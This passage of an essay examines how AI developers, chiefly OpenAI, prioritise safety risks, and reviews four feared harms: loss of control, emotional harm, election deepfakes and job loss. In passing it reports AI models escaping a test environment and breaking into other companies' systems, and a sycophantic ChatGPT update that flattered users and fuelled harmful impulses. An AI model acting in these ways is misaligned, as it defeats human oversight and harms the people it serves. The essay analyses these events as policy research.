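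For a publicly feared risk, how the subjects are divided matters more than the name. The three subjects the spokesperson listed are the three risks that OpenAI tracks. In 2023 OpenAI had also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet listed. A biology specialist has little reason to ask whether dependence deserves more attention than cybersecurity. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could make that comparison, but it isn't clear from either account whether anyone has the job.

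OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), much of the existing text dates from 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching thresholds that were hypothetical then. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models became critical. It had not done so by September 1, 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the extra safeguards this would require.

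Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a training run would be. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for the 2025 framework.

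The changes OpenAI has announced so far are about monitoring, alignment and security. It has given no sign that the new version will bring back persuasion or drop the test that excludes slow harms.

### Why these risks and not others

OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its efforts to reduce each risk depend on the risk's impact and how much the company can affect it today. This is close to the opportunity-cost rule, but OpenAI doesn't publish estimates of impact or of how much its work would help, so outsiders have to infer them from its decisions.

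Expert judgment explains part of the pattern. The Delphi panel rated dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, among the most severe risks, and nearly every framework covers them. The panel's top five also included power centralisation, competition between developers, and false information. OpenAI tracks none of these three, although the panel held developers highly responsible for almost every risk. Frameworks set thresholds for individual models, and testing a single model cannot measure competition between companies.

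OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that ease of measurement affects which risks it tracks. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 and moved them to the research list in 2025, mainly because it can't fully study them without classified information. Nobody at OpenAI could have thought that a nuclear attack had become too minor to track. Difficulty of measurement can explain why OpenAI doesn't track a risk, but not why it removed persuasion from the framework altogether instead of moving it to the research list.

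The beliefs of staff probably shaped the original lists of risks. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, before the European or Californian rules existed, and began it by saying that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks had fallen far short of what was needed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that catastrophic risks aren't the main worry of most AI researchers. People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe are presumably much more likely than other researchers to apply for a job preventing one, and then to help decide what the team works on.

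Their conviction might be correct, but a developer can misjudge even a risk it studies closely. Safety staff had warned for years about events like the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI was still unprepared. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made this mistake even though cybersecurity was already a tracked risk with its own specialists. A developer therefore has reason to be less sure about the risks it hardly studies.

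Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. Almost no paying customer wants help with nerve gas, so a developer loses little revenue by refusing to give it. Reducing dependence could cost much more, because the most dependent users are also among the most loyal. This gives a developer a motive to consider dependence minor or unmeasurable, whether or not it is. On the other hand, a company that cared only about this year's revenue would not have paused its training runs. (It might have done so to reassure business customers and future shareholders, who don't want to read about another breach.)

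OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are strict as written, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

Bad publicity can lead a company to act sooner than its framework does. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. OpenAI also told Axios that its new security measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve. By its own account, however, it paused some work immediately after the breach, so the incident at least affected the timing. Companies don't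 all respond to incidents in the same way. After discovering that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down.

Regulation's influence on developers' risk priorities is the easiest to trace. Harmful manipulation was outside OpenAI's framework, but later got its own heading in a document written to satisfy European and Californian rules. It is much less certain that regulation changed the actual work on manipulation.

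A quick test that reliably predicted which chatbots would make people dependent would help distinguish these explanations. If developers left dependence out mainly because it was hard to measure, we would expect them to start using the test before each release. If they were mostly protecting revenue, they would probably find another reason to leave it out, and if they were mostly following the law, they would wait until a regulator named the risk. At present the documents best support a mixture, in which developers chose most of the original risks because of staff convictions, dropped some because they were hard to measure, and restored one because of the law.

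### What outsiders can't see

None of this evidence shows how a developer divides its safety effort between risks. Outsiders would need to know how many staff and how much computing power went to each risk over time, and which projects managers turned down. Without that information, they cannot tell whether a new team displaced other safety work, or whether a risk missing from the framework is getting serious attention elsewhere.

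OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them to protect safety or its intellectual property. Its employees can request summaries of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. This information would help someone judge how dangerous a model is on the tracked risks, but it wouldn't reveal much about risks OpenAI never tested for.

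Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record how much computing power every job uses and what the job is for, then publish totals by type of activity. They designed this to verify whether companies are slowing the development of more capable AI. They think companies could cheat the basic method too easily, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors.

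Such a database could show how much computing power was used for safety monitoring, which would be a big improvement on a single percentage from OpenAI. It would miss most of the work on dependence or job loss, because research such as interviewing heavy chatbot users needs hardly any computing power. To cover those risks, a developer would have to publish staff time as well. It could report months of work in broad categories, such as weapons, loss of control and users' wellbeing, without telling an attacker anything useful.

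## Four AI risks where public fear and expert opinion diverged

It is too early to judge most public fears about AI, but there is at least some evidence about four: machines escaping human control, chatbots harming people emotionally, faked videos swinging elections, and mass job loss. In each case, an identifiable group of experts thought the public was exaggerating.

### Loss of control

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future, partly because of films about rebellious machines. The association wanted the panel to separate the "myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties.

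Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

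The interim report gives little argument for that comfort, which seems to have been based largely on slow progress. Horvitz and Selman note that AI scientists openly called the field's pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason not to worry yet, but it doesn't show that a very capable machine would be easy to control, and the reason no longer holds if progress speeds up.

Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings in 2009 came from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear well.

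The panel's practical advice has held up better than its forecast. It recommended more research on how to check the full range of a complex system's behaviour. It also recommended security research on malware that learns, though nobody yet had evidence of such attacks. The experts discounted the popular fear but still recommended early work on its more plausible parts.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from a second panel, at Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, similarly found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It described superhuman robots as probably not even possible. It also treated public fear as a hazard, because a suspicious society might slow AI down or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe.

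The word "imminent" was defensible in 2016, but the panel's description of the technology held up less well. The panel said that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application typically took years of specialised research. By the end of 2022, a single chatbot could write code, draft letters and answer questions about history. The 17 panellists also overestimated progress on self-driving vehicles, which they expected to be commonplace soon. Ten years later, most cities still had none.

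#### How well experts have predicted AI's progress

Two panels are a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has checked a larger set of forecasts from a tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 specialists and "superforecasters", who are forecasters with exceptional records. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI also scored higher than expected on three written tests, results the specialists had given chances of between 21% and 44%.

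One advance in language models could produce all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 500, based on the specialists' figures.

Forecasts made closer to the event have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench. Cybench tests hacking skill, the field where a mistake is most dangerous.

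Experts' longer-range forecasts still seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, hard math problems. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. An early success is consistent with a 60% forecast, but probably few of those experts expected it within a year.

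The same panel answered new questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best model at the time could manage 1.5-hour tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That gain was more than four fifths of what the median expert expected by the end of the year.

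The public is still not a better guide to AI's progress than experts are. In the 2022 exercise, educated members of the public were much less accurate than the specialists. In 2026, the public expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2037, while the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Most people who worry about losing control of AI don't seem to have foreseen how fast it would progress.

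Forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI progress did not necessarily misjudge its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so someone who was right about the mathematics medal could still be badly wrong about extinction. But forecasters who underestimate AI's speed also overestimate how long developers have to prepare, which matters to anyone who postpones safety work until a risk is closer.

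#### Experts who became more worried than users

Specialists no longer dismiss the fear. The Delphi panel gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with precautions, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%. Axios describes a near reversal, in which many people who build AI are frightened of it while most users find it only modestly useful. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. A few weeks earlier, according to Constantin, OpenAI had said it underestimated a model that left its test environment.

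Early work on the risk took little money. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, most of it donated by Elon Musk. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by the problem of keeping AI to human intentions, published a method for training a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. Some safety researchers have mixed feelings about that success, because it also made AI far more profitable and so sped up the race to build it.

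The record can't show whether the worst fear, that a failure of AI controls could kill everyone, is justified. A model that breaks into another company's computers is evidence that controls fail and that developers misjudge their own systems, but it is much weaker evidence for that fear. The two panels misjudged how long their reassurance would hold, and they would have served the public better by saying what kind of progress would change their minds.

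### Emotional harm from chatbots

The fear that people will turn to machines for comfort and drift apart is older than ChatGPT, and experts helped raise it. A subgroup of the 2009 panel discussed machines that "appear to care and nurture" but have no feelings. Horvitz and Selman report that the subgroup saw value in more research and in involving psychologists. The Stanford panel listed reduced human contact among the risks of AI in entertainment.

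Specialists and developers discounted overreliance later, when they had to rank it against other harms. The Delphi panel put it near the bottom by severity, and OpenAI's framework for severe risks never covered it.

In March 2025 OpenAI published research with the MIT Media Lab in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In a companion analysis of real conversations, emotional ones were rare. A manager who read both studies could reasonably have concluded that the problem was small and needed watching.

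#### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and in early May published a frank account of what it had missed.

During training, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high score. OpenAI had added a new component to the score, based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so the new component rewarded agreement and weakened the older one that had kept flattery in check. (Training on human approval began partly as a safety technique, so this failure grew out of the early work on loss of control.)

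The usual pre-release tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, so it went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. It also acknowledged that its ongoing research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the process for approving releases.

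OpenAI didn't need a large new team to catch the problem, because it already had people who understood it. But their work could not delay a launch. Including them in the release decision would have taken little extra staff time, though it might have delayed a product that users seemed to like.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to return to this version each day, and that the staff responsible for the chatbot's character had warned that it was too eager to keep conversations going. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. It also described an October 2025 memo in which the head of ChatGPT warned that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5%. This conflict of interest is predictable,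 because the product's measure of success was close to a measure of dependence.

#### How many people it affects

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. An equal share, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000.

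These numbers measure how many distressed people were talking to ChatGPT, but not how many it made worse. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. ChatGPT has so many users that journalists and lawyers could find hundreds of tragic conversations whether it was harmful, harmless or helpful on balance.

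The content of the conversations is better evidence than their number. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August and quoted long exchanges in which, they say, ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides. In January 2026, Google and a smaller company, Character.AI, agreed to settle several similar cases brought by families. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, and a complaint gives one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages. But it's clear without a statistical study that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal teenager.

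OpenAI moved quickly once it decided to act. It consulted more than 170 clinicians and changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI said the updated model behaved as intended 97% of the time in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the version released that summer. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on every new model.

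So a harm that looked too gradual to measure can be partly tested. The tests check only what the chatbot says, not what happens to the person over the next six months. OpenAI wrote the tests and marked the results itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only about three quarters of the answers they judged.

Some of the people the changes were meant to protect didn't want them. When OpenAI replaced the older, warmer model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The protests were probably partly a sign of dependence and partly adults defending something they valued.

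Experts have moved closer to the public on at least one part of this fear. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts expect AI to provide daily companionship for about 15% of adults by 2030. That is 100 times the share of ChatGPT users who showed heightened attachment in 2025. Daily companionship from a chatbot needn't be harmful, but at that scale even a small rate of harm would affect many people.

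### Election deepfakes

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year since ChatGPT and realistic image generators became widely available. In a Pew survey that September, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the presidential candidates. They had reason to worry, because in January voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary.

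Many experts shared the public's fear of false information. The World Economic Forum surveyed nearly 1,500 specialists and leaders for its 2024 risk report, and they ranked false information as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Most of the doubters were researchers who study misinformation.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but the internet already had far more of it than anyone could read. Its influence is limited by demand, and most people see little of it because they mostly follow mainstream news. AI can also make fakes more realistic, but people who spread lies could already edit photographs and mostly didn't bother, since a real picture with a false caption works well enough. The evidence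 that messages tailored to each voter persuade people much better than ordinary ones was weak, and a propagandist would still have to get voters to read them.

Developers sided with the public on election deepfakes. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to develop ways to label and detect AI-made content, respond to deceptive fakes of candidates, and be open about their policies. The accord did not ban anything. OpenAI stopped its image generator from depicting real politicians and later said that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates in the month before the US election.

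The feared flood of AI election misinformation did not come. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 election deepfakes in a database kept by *WIRED* magazine. Half were not meant to deceive, such as a candidate's speech that a campaign translated using a cloned voice. They judged that most of the rest could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European elections, and found no sign that they had changed a result.

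These counts are incomplete. Fact-checkers rate only a small fraction of what people post, and they can miss a convincing fake. A database of reported cases also leaves out anything that spread through private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan were already sceptical of the fear, but they published their classification of each case, so others can check it.

#### Whether the safeguards worked

Developers could answer that little went wrong because they took precautions. The 250,000 refusals don't show whether this is true, because many of those requests must have come from people who wanted a joke for their friends, and someone determined to deceive voters could have used another tool.

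People could easily get around one company's safeguards by using another tool. Free image generators that anyone could run at home had no working restrictions. In August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its Grok chatbot an image generator that would draw the presidential candidates doing almost anything. X filled with absurd pictures of Trump and Harris, but few people seem to have mistaken them for news. If safeguards at the more careful companies had been the main thing preventing widespread deception, the unrestricted tools should have led to it anyway. Its absence supports the researchers who had said that the supply of fake content wasn't what limited deception.

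The safeguards may still have had a small effect. They made casual fakery a little harder, and the publicity about deepfakes probably made journalists and voters quicker to doubt a suspicious recording. We can't be sure how much this mattered, because we can't see how the same election would have gone without the safeguards. But on this evidence, the deepfake threat that most people pictured in 2024 was close to a false alarm.

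AI models did give wrong answers about voting, a less dramatic problem for elections. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a group of journalists and researchers, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to voters' questions, and the raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. That summer, after Biden left the race, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline to get on the ballot had passed in nine states. Five states' election chiefs complained in an open letter, and xAI changed Grok to direct people with election questions to an official government website.

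More than two years later, the problem had shrunk but remained. NPR reported in November 2026 that seven chatbots had been tested for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and that 14% of their October answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for programmers, but the non-profit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

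The test measured how often chatbots were wrong, not how many people missed a vote because of it. Even so, the result is strange for companies that had made election integrity a public priority. A link to the official page would have fixed many of the errors with almost no effort, as xAI had discovered in 2024.

The 2024 record also offers little evidence about persuasion by conversation. In December 2025 a team led by researchers at Cornell and MIT reported in *Nature* that a short chat with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political adverts typically do. Participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which most voters wouldn't do with a propagandist, but people who already chat with an AI model every day are easier to reach. Simon and his colleagues were right that deepfakes would do little in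 2024. Their doubts about persuasion now look weaker, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework eight months before the *Nature* paper.

### Job loss

Public fear of losing work to AI has been strong and steady, but in 2024 only a quarter of experts from AI conferences were highly concerned. The experts had some reason to be less worried, since earlier waves of automation had eliminated particular jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment, and early studies of chatbots found little effect on work. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours, even in the most exposed occupations.

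Some developers were more alarmed than the economists. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

#### What developers measure

Developers have mostly responded with research. In a 2023 paper, OpenAI staff and a University of Pennsylvania economist estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of how well models do real work from 44 occupations. OpenAI has also promised a jobs platform and certificates in AI skills, which help workers somewhat and also sell AI.

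Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble and records whether people delegate the whole task or work through it with the model. In the first edition, 43% of use was delegation. By September 2025, delegation made up 77% of use among businesses that build Claude into their own software.

In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined payroll data with Anthropic's record of what people ask Claude to do, which can't show on its own whether anyone lost a job. They found that employment of young workers had fallen mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and much less where people used it as an assistant. Only Anthropic could have supplied the usage record. A small team produced it, probably without taking much away from the work on weapons risks.

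In-house research may be biased in the company's favour. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, at least one because he felt the work was drifting towards advocacy for the company. OpenAI denied suppressing unwelcome findings. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which is a good reason to release the data and let others draw the conclusions.

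#### What has happened to young workers

In August 2026 the same Stanford team reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their first paper, a year earlier, had put the relative decline at 13%. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen.

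Those two findings can both be true. A firm with 100 staff might lose ten each year and replace them with ten school-leavers or graduates. If it hires only seven, entry-level recruitment falls by 30%, but the firm shrinks by just 3% in the first year. Existing staff may notice little because nobody has been laid off, and the harm falls on the three people who weren't hired. Total employment would therefore be slow to show this kind of loss.

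Statistics Canada's results suggest that AI isn't to blame for all of the fall in hiring of young people. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that the agency had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom came at about the same time as ChatGPT, and both hit new recruits hardest. Comparing more exposed with less exposed jobs, as the Stanford and French researchers did, only partly separates these effects from AI's, because technology firms are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates.

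Experts don't expect entry-level hiring to recover quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, and some name AI as a cause.

As of the end of 2026, the public's fear of mass unemployment hasn't come true. A narrower harm to young workers in exposed jobs is plausible, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain. All of these studies also measure past effects. The Danish study may already be a poor guide to the present, and if models keep improving at their recent pace, data from 2025 will be a poor guide to 2028.

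#### Whether it is safety work

Job loss would come from a model working as intended, whereas sycophancy and giving the wrong polling date are faults in the model. A safety engineer can make a model refuse to help with a nerve agent, but making it refuse to do bookkeeping would not be useful, since that is the work the customer paid for.

Governments also control most of the remedies. A developer that delayed its automation tools to protect clerks would probably lose the business to a rival, and the clerks would keep their jobs for a few more months at most.

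Besides sharing data on how customers use its models, a developer can warn governments early, because it knows months in advance what its next model will be able to automate. A labour ministry with this information could start retraining people before the layoffs. Giving this warning is closer to a duty of disclosure than to safety engineering, and the developer's economics or policy team can do it. A developer that withholds the information for commercial reasons can't also argue that job loss is the government's problem, because it has made the government's work harder.

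### How the four cases compare

| Fear | Who discounted it | Where it stood in December 2026 | Early effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Expert panels in 2009 and 2016 | Serious failures of control; the catastrophe itself unsettled | Cheap in 2015, expensive by 2026 |
| Emotional harm | Risk specialists and developers, when ranking it | Sound for some users; the number harmed unknown | Cheap, but unwelcome commercially |
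| Election deepfakes | Misinformation researchers | Largely a false alarm for 2024; wrong voting answers a real problem | Cheap |
| Job loss | AI conference experts in 2024 | Mass unemployment has not arrived; some evidence of harm to young workers | Measurement cheap, remedies expensive |

Emotional harm is the clearest case of a fear that deserved more effort than it got. The evidence doesn't show how many people chatbots have hurt, but OpenAI has admitted that it released a model that reinforced people's worst impulses and had no test that would have stopped the release. The fear of deepfakes has been borne out least, yet more companies publicly committed in advance to addressing it than any of the other three, with pledges that didn't threaten anyone's revenue. This counts against the view that developers respond to the best-founded fears.

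The public often expected trouble correctly but misjudged what form it would take. People imagined robot uprisings, but the first notable escape was by a hacking model in a test. They imagined fake videos of candidates, while chatbots were giving voters the wrong deadline. A developer that had worked only on the scenarios people imagined would have missed much of the actual trouble. Asking people what they fear is a good way to choose where to look, but the search needs to go beyond the specific scenarios they describe.

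Early work on these risks took few resources when developers were only gathering information, through a four-week study, a sycophancy test, or an index of how customers use a model. It required more of them when they had to give up a popular chatbot personality or use a fifth more computing on the runs they monitored. Starting early helped with loss of control, where a few million dollars made a large difference because hardly anyone was working on the problem. It would have helped less with jobs, since even perfect data in 2023 wouldn't have given developers the power to fund retraining.

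Like lists of past scares, four famous cases can't show how often public fears are sound. The verdicts on two of them could also change within a few years. A bad recession could reveal that firms no longer need many of the people they lay off, and convincing live video could make the deepfake fear look premature rather than mistaken.
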